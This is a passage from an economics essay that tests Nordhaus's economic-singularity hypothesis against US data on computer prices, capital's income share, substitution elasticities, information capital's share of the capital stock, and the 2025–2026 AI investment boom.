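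Byrne and Corrado (2015) constructed new price measures for 14 types of communications equipment, covering 1963 to 2009. Their index for US production fell by 9.8% a year from 1985, while the official producer price index hardly moved. The prices of some products, including cellular phone systems, fell by 15–20% a year, about as fast as computer prices. In *ICT Prices and ICT Services*, Byrne and Corrado (2016) again find that official figures substantially understate the price declines, this time for information and communications technology more broadly.

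Software is harder to price than hardware because much of it is never sold. When a bank writes its own payment system, there is no sale price to record, so statisticians commonly use the cost of programmers instead. A price index based on that cost doesn't reflect increases in how much programmers produce per hour. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, a paper from a UK productivity research organisation, also challenges conventional measures of software prices.

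A rough calculation shows how much such errors could matter. Information-processing equipment and software together made up 5.3% of private fixed assets in 2012. Suppose the official figures understated the price decline of all of these assets by ten percentage points a year, as they did for communications equipment. Capital as a whole would then have become cheaper relative to wages by about 1.0% a year in 2000–2012, instead of 0.5%. The capital-output ratio would have risen by about 0.3% a year instead of falling by 0.2%. The rise might be slightly smaller, because output includes computers and would need correcting too. The second test would change sign, but a rise of 0.3% a year is still far from the rapid increase Nordhaus was looking for.

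Better price data would do even less to change the finding that the elasticity of substitution is below one. An elasticity of 0.60 for computers means that their share fell by 0.4% for every 1% fall in their relative price. If the true price fall was twice as large as the official one, the same loss of share implies an elasticity of 0.80. Larger corrections bring the estimate closer to one but never past it, because a product that gets cheaper and still loses share has an elasticity below one. This calculation takes the shares as given, but errors in the price indexes affect them somewhat too, because statisticians also use the indexes to revalue older machines.

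### Computer prices since 2012

Nordhaus's figures for the price test and the capital-output ratio stop in 2012, and the published article probably didn't extend them. The capital-stock file that Nordhaus deposited in the article's archive dates from June 2014.

Official computer prices stopped falling at almost the same time, after half a century of steep decline. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis index was 102.4 in 2012, fell to a low of 96.3 in 2020 and rose to 103.7 in 2025.

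Computers continued to get cheaper relative to other capital goods because the prices of those goods rose faster. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment (chain-type price index)*, which covers all new private capital goods, rose by 24% between 2017 and 2025, while computer prices rose by 4%. Computers therefore became about 2% cheaper each year relative to capital goods as a whole. The bureau's price index for information processing equipment and software fell by 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, even though equipment prices rose, so software prices seem to have fallen outright.

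The overall price of capital shows no sign of the predicted collapse. New capital goods rose in price by 3.6% a year between 2021 and 2025. For capital to get cheaper relative to wages, hourly pay had to rise faster than that, and to match the relative decline of the 1990s, it had to rise by about 5% a year.

The bureau also estimates how much the value of existing private assets changes beyond general inflation. Its *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* shows gains of $0.8 trillion in 2020, $3.7 trillion in 2021 and $2.1 trillion in 2022, followed by losses of $1.2 trillion in 2023 and $0.5 trillion in 2024. Over the five years, capital became more expensive relative to other things. These assets include houses, so much of the gain could come from the pandemic housing boom and have nothing to do with information technology.

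More recently, computer prices have started to rise. They rose 5.0% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, including 3.3% in the last three months, according to quarterly figures from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The shortage of memory chips is a plausible cause, since every computer contains memory.

Whatever pushed up computer prices in early 2026 was probably specific to computing. In the bureau's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series, prices of information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026. Prices of industrial equipment didn't change that quarter, after rising at annual rates of 8.6% and 6.9% in the previous two quarters. A memory shortage is a plausible cause of the increase in computer prices, but the index can't establish this because it measures the price of whole machines and can't separate costlier memory from other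 costly components or higher profit margins.

A temporary rise of this size hardly affects the test for all capital. If computers still make up about 0.5% of the stock, a 5% increase in their price makes capital as a whole 0.025% more expensive. The increase adds half a percentage point a year to the ten-year average price change for computers alone, but this effect disappears if prices fall back once chip supply catches up.

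The rise is a bigger problem because it can make the test point in the wrong direction. According to the bureau, business investment in computers was 73.3% higher in money terms in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 65.4% higher after adjusting for prices. Firms bought far more computers even though they cost more, so demand must have increased. When a surge in demand raises both price and share, as a craze for a consumer product can, the elasticity appears to be below one, no matter how easily computers can replace other inputs.

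An approaching singularity could at first raise the price of computers. If firms found that computers could do much more of their employees' work, they would order computers faster than chip factories could expand. The price test would then turn negative just when a warning mattered most. A speculative boom could produce the same orders, and the price of computers would look the same in either case.

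Such a surge has the opposite effect on the capital-output ratio. Real investment in computers has grown by at least a third a year since early 2025, far faster than output, so the ratio for computers has very likely started climbing steeply again. The identity implies that this increase comes from higher spending, since the official price was not falling.

The closest official indicator for capital as a whole is private depreciation, the yearly loss in value from wear and obsolescence. The bureau's *Real consumption of fixed capital* shows it rising by about 3.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, after adjusting for prices. That is faster than the US economy usually grows, but depreciation also rises when firms move from long-lived buildings to computers that they replace after a few years. Depreciation could therefore grow faster than output even if the capital-output ratio stayed the same.

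## Capital's share of national income

Capital's share of national income reflects how businesses respond to cheaper computers. In the growth model, it rises if capital replaces labour easily. The capital-share test was one of only two with positive results in 2015.

### A test that needs no price index

The labour share is workers' pay divided by the value of output, both in current money. If a company produces output worth $10 million and pays its workers $6 million, its labour share is 60%, however much faster its computers have become. An official computer price index that falls too slowly distorts the capital-output ratio, but it doesn't change payroll or revenue. Nordhaus therefore suggests that the two tests in current money, this one and information capital's share of the capital stock, may be the most useful of the seven.

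Price indexes affect the net capital share, which leaves out depreciation, because statisticians value worn-out capital at the price of replacing it. Nordhaus used the gross share, which includes depreciation.

The test also assumes that markets are competitive. The growth model's prediction is about α, the response of output to effective capital. Nobody can observe α directly, so Nordhaus uses capital's share of income instead, but the two are equal only in competitive markets.

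### The rise since 2000

Nordhaus calculated the share of income that did not go to labour for 1948–2013, both for the whole US economy and for non-farm business. He considers the business figures cleaner because the whole economy includes owner-occupied homes and government capital. He then fitted straight-line trends that could change slope in 1990 or in 2000. The table gives his coefficients in percentage points a year, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

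| Sector | Year of the break | Trend | Coefficient after the break | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1990 | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Whole economy | 2000 | −0.02 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Non-farm business | 1990 | −0.15 | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| Non-farm business | 2000 | −0.10 | +0.42 | +0.32 |

He reads the coefficients as the yearly rise in capital's share since 2000, which gives 0.47 points for the whole economy and 0.42 for non-farm business. On this basis he counts the test as positive. But he says the regressions have breaks in the trend, which suggests that each coefficient measures the change from the earlier slope. The actual rise would then be the earlier slope plus that change, shown in the last column. For non-farm business since 1990, that sum is close to zero, so the positive result depends heavily on the years after 2000.

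In Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. If the US share rose by 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the years in the regression. That date implies a share of about 39% in 2013, since a rise of 41 points would take 87 years. From the same starting point, the share would reach 80% in about 2104 at 0.45 points a year, and in about 2141 at 0.32 points a year, the rate for non-farm business. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus extends the data to 2015 and again arrives at 2100.

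Nordhaus calls the projection "primitive". The growth model predicts that the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows by a certain percentage each year, rather than that capital's share rises in a straight line. A rise of 0.47 points from a starting share of 39% means that this ratio grows by about 2% a year. If it kept growing at 2%, capital's share would reach 80% after a little over 90 years, so replacing the straight line with the model's curve changes the projection little. The cause of the rise matters much more, because only some causes could continue for a century. He admits that economists do not understand the cause well.

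### Information capital in the model, all capital in the data

The growth model groups labour with all capital except information capital, but the test uses all income not counted as labour income. According to Nordhaus, this includes depreciation, mineral royalties, interest, the income of self-employed business owners and even some wages.

The mismatch affects the predicted date of the singularity. Suppose information capital earns 5% of national income, other capital 34% and labour 61%. Suppose also that σ is 1.25 and that effective information capital grows 10% a year relative to everything else. The ratio of information capital's share to the rest then grows by 2% a year, and the share takes about 217 years to rise from 5% to 80%. From 39%, where the extrapolation starts, it takes a little over 90 years. Both times would be shorter in the full model, because capital growth speeds up,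 but the lower starting share would still mean a later singularity.

Capital's total share can also rise without any change in information capital, because higher rents and oil royalties raise it. In the model, these increases would count as income of the slow-growing input, so they would, if anything, be evidence against a singularity.

Information capital's share of income could also grow without much change in the total capital share. If it doubled from 5% to 10% and all other shares shrank in proportion, labour's share would fall from 61% to 57.8%. The total capital share would rise by only 3.2 percentage points, equal to about seven years of growth at the trend since 2000. If online shops replaced shop buildings and the number of workers stayed the same, the total capital share might not change.

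If computers were replacing workers, we would therefore expect capital's total share to rise, but a rise is weak evidence that they are. We can learn more by looking at what else reduced labour's share.

### Housing, accounting rules and profits

National accountants treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, and almost all of this imaginary rent counts as capital income. When homes become scarcer, capital's share therefore rises even if machines have not replaced any workers. Matthew Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, examined seven large rich economies since 1948. Their net capital share fell until the 1970s and then rose. The increase over the whole period came entirely from housing, while in the rest of the economy the fall and the rise roughly cancelled out.

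Housing explains less of the post-2000 rise in capital's share that Nordhaus found, because the share also rose in non-farm business, which excludes owner-occupied homes. Rognlie's result covers the whole postwar period, so it is consistent with a recent rise outside housing that offset an earlier fall.

A change in accounting rules may matter more. Suppose a company sells goods worth $100 and pays its workers $60, of which $10 goes to researchers. If research counts as a running cost, the company's output is $100 and the labour share is 60%. If research counts as an investment, the company has also produced an asset worth $10. Its output is $110, its workers still earn $60, and the labour share is 54.5%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting software as investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013, and recalculated earlier years to match. As companies spent more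 on these things, the gap between the labour shares under the two rules widened.

Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, reversed these changes in the accounts and found no downward trend in the US labour share since the late 1940s. The decline is still real. Software is information capital, and so is research under the widest definition, so a growing share for them is close to what Nordhaus wanted to detect. The weak point is the rule that assigns all of the additional $10 to capital. When researchers hold shares in their company, they receive some of it, and the accounts understate what labour earns.

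Self-employed people's income is also hard to divide between labour and capital, because it pays for both their work and their equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees and counts the remainder as capital income. If a law partner earns $1 million for 2,000 hours of work and employees average $40 an hour, this method assigns $80,000 to labour and $920,000 to capital, even though the partner may own very little equipment. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the published decline in labour's share to this method. They considered the move of labour-intensive production abroad the leading explanation for the rest.

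The fourth explanation is that weak competition can raise capital's share of income without changing α. A company with little competition can charge more than its costs, and the excess profit counts as capital income even though it is not a return on any machine or building. If prices are m times costs, the labour share is (1 − α)/m. With α fixed at 0.35, an increase in m from 1 to 1.1 lowers the labour share from 65% to 59%.

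In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Simcha Barkai (2020) tried to separate the return to capital from pure profit for US corporations outside finance. He calculated the return that capital needed to earn by multiplying the value of the corporations' capital by its user cost, which is the cost of using a capital good for a year, including interest, wear and any fall in its price. He counted whatever remained after this return, wages and taxes as pure profit. Between 1984 and 2014, the share of pure profit rose by about 13 percentage points, while labour's share and capital's share excluding profit both fell. If he is right, α probably fell as well, and Nordhaus's test should have come out negative.

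But this calculation finds profit by subtraction, so any error in the other items ends up in the profit figure. Interest rates fell steeply over those thirty years, which lowered the return that investors seemed to require on capital. If investors demanded a larger reward for risk, or if companies owned valuable software and know-how that were left out of the accounts, some of the profit was really a return on capital.

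We can't add these explanations together, because two of them each account for the whole decline under a different definition of the share. Nordhaus, who cites the work on housing and self-employment, calls his estimate "probably an upper bound" on the change.

### How easily capital replaces labour

A more direct approach is to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman did this in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) by comparing countries. Labour's share had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since around 1980, and it had fallen more in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. They inferred an elasticity of about 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, and concluded that cheaper investment goods explain about half of the decline.

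This explanation is hard to apply to Nordhaus's own figures for the United States, which imply that capital as a whole, including buildings, became slightly more expensive relative to output. An elasticity above one would then have pushed capital's share down.

Most other estimates of σ are below one. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval examined how much more capital per worker US factories use where wages are higher, and allowed for customers switching away from labour-intensive factories when wages rise. They estimated σ at about 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. But manufacturing is a small part of the US economy, and much office work may be easier or harder to automate.

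Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Researchers tend to publish results that look plausible and statistically significant, which leaves many low estimates unpublished. After correcting for this bias and favoring the methods they consider best, Gechert and colleagues estimated 0.3. The correction for publication bias relies on a statistical pattern in the estimates, but choosing the best methods requires judgement.

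Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, fitted the constant-elasticity formula to national data. They estimated an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, with an error range entirely below one, and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries together, with a range from about 0.33 to 1.10.

The table shows how capital's share would change under each of these elasticities. In 2000–2012, quality-adjusted capital fell by 0.2% a year relative to output. If output per hour grew at its long-run average of 2.2% a year, capital per hour grew by about 2% a year. The last column applies the share formula to that growth, starting from a capital share of 39%.

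| Estimate | Data | σ | Effect on capital's share, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Differences between countries | 1.25 | +0.1 |
| Autor and Kausik | United States, 1954–2019 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Autor and Kausik | Eleven other countries, mostly 1995–2021 | 0.72 | −0.2 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US factories | 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Gechert and colleagues | 121 studies, corrected | 0.3 | −1.1 |

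Even the highest elasticity explains only about a fifth of the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus measured, which was 0.47 points a year. With a σ of 1.25, effective capital per hour would have had to grow by about 10% a year to produce the whole rise. That matches the rate in Nordhaus's simulation but is five times the rate in the official data. Information equipment and software were only about a twentieth of the capital stock, so errors in the price indexes would have to be enormous to account for the difference.

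Nordhaus reviewed the earlier estimates in 2017, concluded that the elasticity σ cannot be reliably distinguished from one, and rated this test "ambiguous". He added that σ seems to have been higher in recent years if capital's income share equals α. This inference relies on the same rise in capital's share as the share test, so the two tests are not independent evidence.

### A rising capital share with an elasticity below one

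If σ is below one, more capital per worker reduces capital's share. A rising share must then come from something the growth model holds constant.

Capital's share may have risen because technology made workers more effective faster than it made capital more effective, leaving capital scarce, but the numbers do not fit this explanation well. It is also the opposite of a singularity, in which information capital becomes abundant. At a σ of 0.7, a rise of 0.47 points a year requires effective capital to fall by about 4.6% a year relative to effective labour. Since capital per hour was rising by 2% a year, each hour of work would have had to become about 6.6% more effective every year. Output per hour would then have grown by almost 5% a year, more than twice its long-run average.

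Automation is a better candidate, because b, the weight of capital in the production function, rises when machines take over tasks that only people could do before. Capital's share can then rise even though σ, which describes substitution within a given set of tasks, stays below one. If b rose all the way to one, output would again be proportional to effective capital and growth would accelerate, as it does in Nordhaus's model. Progress is steady in his model, but b would stop rising whenever engineers stopped automating additional tasks, and it would fall if new tasks for people appeared. Extrapolating from his simulation therefore gives little information about the timing.

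Automation can reduce labour's share without making workers poorer. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so wages rise if automation raises output per hour by more than it reduces the share. Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share contributed about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

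The sign of this effect depends on the unit they use to measure capital. In their formula, a shift from labour to capital leaves output unchanged when capital per hour of work equals one unit, and raises output when capital per hour is above one unit. An hour of work in the United States uses far more than one dollar of capital but less than a thousand dollars, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse the result. They also assume competition, and point out that a fall in the labour share caused by market power would lower wages directly.

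### The labour share in 2026

The labour share in US non-farm business fell to 53.0% of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It averaged 55.6% in the 2020s up to late 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic-language report *تراجع حصة العمال من الناتج الإجمالي الأمريكي إلى أدنى مستوى*.

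The Bureau repeatedly announced record lows during 2026, but it revised them. Although the share needs no price index, it depends on estimates of pay and output that change as better data arrive.

| Quarter | Labour share as first published | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | At least 54.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then at least 53.0% |
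| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | None yet |

The two "at least" figures follow from later announcements of record lows. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports, for example, that 54.1% was a record low because the Bureau had revised the lower figure from January. In September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its second-quarter figure to 52.8%. It must have raised that figure to at least 53.0% by November, because the third quarter was then the lowest on record. Revisions of up to 0.4 points are nearly as large as the annual trend Nordhaus measured, so a single year's change is weak evidence.

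In the figures available in August 2026, labor's share had fallen 1.7 points in one year, from 54.6% to 52.9%, which left capital's share at about 47%. If capital's share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2046. At Nordhaus's rate for non-farm business, 0.42 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2105.

We can trace the drop with an identity:

growth of labour share = growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour − growth of output prices.

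In its August edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that hourly pay rose 3.6%, output per hour 2.1% and prices 4.7% for all business, including farms, in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The labour share therefore fell by about 3.2% of its value, which matches the drop of 1.7 percentage points. Output per hour grew at about its average pace since 1947, but prices rose faster than pay, so an hour's pay bought about 1% less of what businesses produced. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, wages rise rapidly relative to prices while labour's share falls.

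Inflation is a more likely cause of this drop than computing, since pay often takes time to catch up with prices. Talking Points Memo also reports that the war in Iran had raised oil and gas prices to their highest level in years. Expensive oil increases the income of American oil producers much more than their payrolls, which lowers the labour share. Pay may have lagged prices by less than it first seemed, because the Bureau's November revision raised second-quarter pay growth from an annual rate of 2.6% to 4.0%.

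In the data that Autor and Kausik use, the US labour share fell by an average of 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, but in Japan, the United Kingdom and nine countries of the European Union, it rose by an average of 0.06% a year from 1995 to about 2021. Businesses in all these countries can buy the same computers at similar prices. If cheap computing were the main cause of the US decline, labour's share should have fallen elsewhere as well, unless American companies were much quicker to replace workers with computers. Differences in market power, unions or accounting practice could more easily explain the contrast. However, the two periods differ, and the average for the other countries may hide declines in some of them.

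Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) lists artificial intelligence as a potential cause of the decline in workers' share, alongside automation, weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad. Economists cited by Al-Eqtisadiah consider it too early to determine AI's effect. If AI systems were doing employees' work, output per hour should grow faster than pay. But in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew by 4.5% and output per hour by 2.1%, so workers' share could fall only because prices rose. AI might also have raised capital's share through the profits of companies that sell scarce chips and computing power. Demand for AI would have this effect even if AI had not yet replaced any workers at the companies using it.

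## The weight of information capital in the capital stock

If computers are taking over work, businesses should own more of them relative to buildings, vehicles and other machines. The second test with a positive result in 2015 measures information capital's share of the value of the capital stock.

### A slow rise from 1960 to 2012

Nordhaus applied the test to US private fixed assets, which include homes as well as business property. Intellectual property (software, research and artistic works) rose from 2.8% of the value of these assets in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012. Software alone rose from almost nothing to 1.6%. Information-processing equipment, which includes computers and communications equipment, peaked at about 4.5% in 1990 and then fell to 3.7%.

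The test is positive because intellectual property's share of the capital stock is rising, but the share is small and rises slowly, so Nordhaus put the singularity more than a century away on this measure. The earlier formula for capital goods assumes that the ratio of information capital to all other capital grows by a steady percentage each year. For intellectual property, that ratio grew by about 1.7% a year, and at that pace intellectual property would make up half of the stock about 160 years after 2012. Extending the same figures in a straight line gives more than 600 years.

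The result also depends on what counts as information capital. Research and artistic works account for 2.0 of the 3.6 percentage points by which intellectual property's share rose. A drug company's research raises this share even if computers replace no workers. Equipment and software alone made up 5.3% of the stock in 2012, and the decline in equipment since 1990 had offset at least half of software's gain over the same period.

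### Why a small stock can earn a large income

The growth model's main prediction is about information capital's share of income, which is larger than its share of the stock. Computers wear out and lose value within a few years, so each dollar invested in them has to earn more per year than a dollar invested in a building. This required yearly income is called the user cost of capital.

Suppose an investor buys a machine at price P, rents it out for a year and then sells it. If a fraction δ of the machine has worn out and a new one now costs P′, the investor receives the rent R plus P′(1 − δ). Competition should make this exactly as profitable as lending the money at an interest rate r. Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, write this condition as

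[R + P′(1 − δ)] / P = 1 + r.

Let π be the percentage change in the price of a new machine, which is negative if machines get cheaper. Leaving out the small product of δ and π, the condition becomes

user cost = R/P = r + δ − π.

The table applies the formula to computers and buildings. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| | Computers | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Interest (r) | 5% | 5% |
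| Depreciation (δ) | 30% | 3% |
| Price change (π) | −15% | +1% |
| User cost, as a share of value | 50% | 7% |

If computers make up 10% of a capital stock worth $100 and buildings make up the rest, the computers have to earn $5.00 a year and the buildings $6.30. Computers therefore receive 44% of capital income. Under the exact condition, the price decline affects only the part of the machine that has not worn out, so computers have a user cost of 45.5% and receive 42% of capital income.

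The same stock can earn a different income if prices change at a different rate. If computers stop getting cheaper, their user cost falls to 35% and their share of capital income to 36%, even though they are still 10% of the stock. Official computer prices have hardly changed since 2012, so a given share of the stock probably implies a smaller share of income than before.

Investment figures confirm that intellectual property loses value quickly. Poleg's *What American Business Capital Is Made Of* puts intellectual property at 15.1% of US business capital in 2024 but 40.5% of new investment. New investment per dollar of capital was thus almost four times as high for intellectual property as for other business capital. Some of the investment in intellectual property enlarged the stock, but much of it replaced software and research that had become obsolete.

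Eden and Gaggl used the user-cost condition to divide US capital income between information and communication technology (ICT) and other capital. They counted software, communications equipment and computers, including home computers, as ICT. Income from ICT capital rose from 0.63% of national income in 1950 to 4.1% in 2013. By 2013 it made up almost a tenth of all capital income, although information equipment and software were only about a twentieth of private fixed assets.

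This gap is smaller than in the illustrative example because the two groups differ less. ICT depreciated by 14% to 21% a year, depending on the date. Other capital, which includes cars and factory machines, depreciated by 7% on average.

Since 1950, ICT capital's share of income has risen by about half as much as labour's share has fallen. The rest of the fall reflects a higher share for other capital, and after 2001 that increase came entirely from homes and other structures. Rising rents would explain the increase after 2001 better than computers replacing workers would.

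The projected singularity is earlier when based on ICT's income instead of its capital stock, but it is still more than a century away. The ratio of ICT's income to all other income grew by about 3% a year between 1950 and 2013. If that continued, ICT would reach 80% of national income in about 2160. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% at that share. The estimate assumes that ICT earns its user cost. If buyers overestimate what their computers will earn, the actual income is lower.

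### The stock since 2012

Intellectual property made up 7.7% of private fixed assets at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). In the same accounts, the share for 2012 is now 6.5%, slightly above the figure Nordhaus used. The ratio of intellectual property to other capital grew by about 1.5% a year between 2012 and 2024, a little more slowly than in the previous half century.

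Rising property prices can hide growth in information capital. Between 2020 and 2022, the value of intellectual property rose by 18%, but its share of all private assets fell from 7.6% to 7.0% because the total value of those assets rose by 28%. Leaving out homes does not fully remove this effect. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' figures for business assets alone, the share fell from 14.6% to 13.8% over the same two years, before rising to 15.1% in 2024.

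A research group at Stanford now publishes a scoreboard of the kind Nordhaus wanted. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) includes three measures of information capital among its twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated them as follows:

| Measure | Rating | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild evidence | Back at levels of the early 2000s |
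| Software as a share of software and research | Mild evidence | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong evidence | Continuing its earlier upward trend |

Information capital's share of the capital stock can count as "strong evidence" even if it is rising no faster than before. The Stanford researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate what could have happened afterwards if the trend had stopped in 2010. They rate a recent value as mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values, and as strong evidence from the 95th. They chose this method because they regard a persistent trend as evidence too. Across all twelve indicators, they see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

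### The AI investment boom

The capital stock figures end in 2024, so they miss most of the recent surge in investment. US investment in information-processing equipment and software rose from $1,194 billion in 2024 to $1,381 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Computers accounted for almost half of the increase. Investment in them rose 51%, from $179 billion to $271 billion, while investment in software rose only 9%.

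The surge continued in 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026) shows investment at an annual rate of $1,562 billion in the first quarter, 19% more than a year earlier. That is about 5% of US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, compared with about 4.4% at the peak of the previous technology boom in 2000.

These figures leave out data-centre buildings, which national accountants count as structures, and include much software that has nothing to do with AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore adds together spending on computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment. This spending reached about 1.5% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. AI accounted for about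 0.8% of GDP, but that figure is approximate because Epoch AI attributes all spending on computers above the earlier trend to AI and relies on its own estimate of spending on networking equipment.

The largest technology companies' budgets are larger still. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other big data centre operators was approaching $400 billion a year in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025*. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) put the major technology companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure for 2026 at $700 billion. These companies build data centres worldwide, so we can't simply divide their spending by US GDP.

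Economists disagree about how much the boom has added to US growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to CRE Daily. Without this investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%. But if a company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10,000, and GDP doesn't change. Ovide reports that estimates for 2025 range from a minimal contribution to half of growth or more, largely because of such imports.

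The dispute matters less for the capital-stock test, since an imported server adds as much to the stock as one made in the United States. The stock excludes computing power that American businesses rent from abroad, but there is little of it. Imports of computer services, which include foreign AI subscriptions, ran at about $19 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Knightley, an economist at the bank ING.

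### Substitution or expectations

A company that spends $100 billion on servers needs them to earn about $50 billion a year at the illustrative user cost above. It may expect this income because its servers already do work that people used to do, or because it hopes they will. The spending adds the same amount to the capital stock in either case. Nordhaus's growth model does not capture this difference, because its economy always invests the same fraction of output.

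An investment boom can be misleading, as the late 1990s show. DBnomics' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, a yearly version of the official series, shows that investment nearly doubled, from $227 billion in 1994 to $451 billion in 2000. It then fell by 14% in two years and did not exceed its 2000 peak until 2006.

Intellectual property's share of private assets rose from 5.3% in 1995 to 6.2% in 2000. The ratio of intellectual property to other capital grew by about 3.3% a year, twice the long-run pace. An economist running the test in 2000 could have taken this for the start of an acceleration. By 2006 the share had fallen back to 5.5%, and it did not return to its 2000 level until 2010.

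The property boom, rather than the collapse in technology spending, was the main reason for this reversal. Businesses' intellectual property gained value every year and was worth 35% more in 2006 than in 2000, but homes and other buildings gained more. The share can therefore mislead in two ways, since high hopes can raise it and expensive property can lower it.

Today's boom relies more on computers, which lose value quickly. At the illustrative rates of depreciation and price decline, a $100 server is worth about $60 after one year and $21 after three. If disappointed companies cut their orders, computers' share of the capital stock would fall within a few years. If the share instead stayed high while companies replaced their servers several times, that would be better evidence of substitution, because buyers would by then know how much they earn from the machines.

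Scarcity can also temporarily raise information capital's share of the capital stock without any additional computing power. Statisticians value old computers at current prices, so the rise in computer prices in early 2026 made the existing stock worth more.

### How easily software and computers replace workers

Even a lasting rise in information capital's share could mean that it is replacing other capital rather than workers. The elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour measures how easily one can replace the other. Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, estimated an elasticity of 1.6 between software and labour, but only 0.6 between equipment and labour, for Korea, where company accounts list software separately. An earlier draft (Aum and Shin, 2022) gave similar figures of 1.7 and 0.5.

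Their method extends Oberfield and Raval's method for US factories, which compares regions with different wages. They assume that software and equipment cost about the same everywhere in Korea. They isolate the part of the wage differences that comes from outside influences, because local conditions can affect both wages and software use.

The result could explain why most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole are below one, even though labour's share has fallen in many countries. Cheaper equipment raises labour's share, while cheaper software lowers it. Aum and Shin attribute two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software. Software replacing workers directly accounts for only part of this. Companies that use more software also charge more relative to their costs, which matters as much as substitution. Production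 also moved towards companies that use a lot of software and pay out less of their income as wages.

Another weakness of the company accounts in the 2022 draft is that they count only software bought from outside. A bank that dismisses its programmers and buys a finished payment system may have replaced them with its supplier's programmers, but in the accounts it seems to have replaced labour with software.

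Eden and Gaggl estimated elasticities for the United States from changes over time. They distinguish routine work, such as office administration and factory production, from non-routine work, such as management, the professions and personal services. Their equation for ICT and non-routine labour is

ln(ICT income / non-routine labour income) = constant + 0.30 × ln(ICT capital / non-routine labour).

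The slope equals (σ − 1)/σ in the constant-elasticity formula, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 1.4. Routine labour is much easier to replace, with an elasticity of about 8 between it and the combination of ICT and non-routine labour.

These estimates are weaker than they look. Eden and Gaggl fitted the equation to smooth trends for 1967–2013, so its 47 yearly observations contain little more information than two growth rates. These are the growth of ICT's income and of its quantity, both relative to non-routine labour, and the slope is essentially one divided by the other. If companies had found new uses for computers for some other reason, that would also show up as substitution. They also had to assume that workers move freely between the two kinds of work. When they treated the two as separate kinds of labour, the data did not fit their model.

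If these elasticities stayed constant, both models would meet Nordhaus's condition for a singularity. Both production functions still give some output without labour if there is enough other capital. In Aum and Shin's function, software could even produce output without any equipment, although software cannot run without computers. The estimated elasticity may describe companies that use somewhat more software than their competitors, but it cannot hold for an economy that has almost nothing but software.

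Eden and Gaggl's simulation shows a limited effect rather than a singularity because it assumes that ICT prices stop falling in 2013. The price decline up to that year, along with faster depreciation, lowers labour's share by 3.5 percentage points and eventually raises output by about 14%. With continued progress, the effect would be larger but would build slowly. In 2013, non-routine workers earned about nine times as much as ICT capital. For ICT income to match theirs at a slope of 0.30, ICT capital per non-routine worker would have to grow about 1,500-fold, which would take about 75 years at 10% a year.

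## Productivity and wage growth

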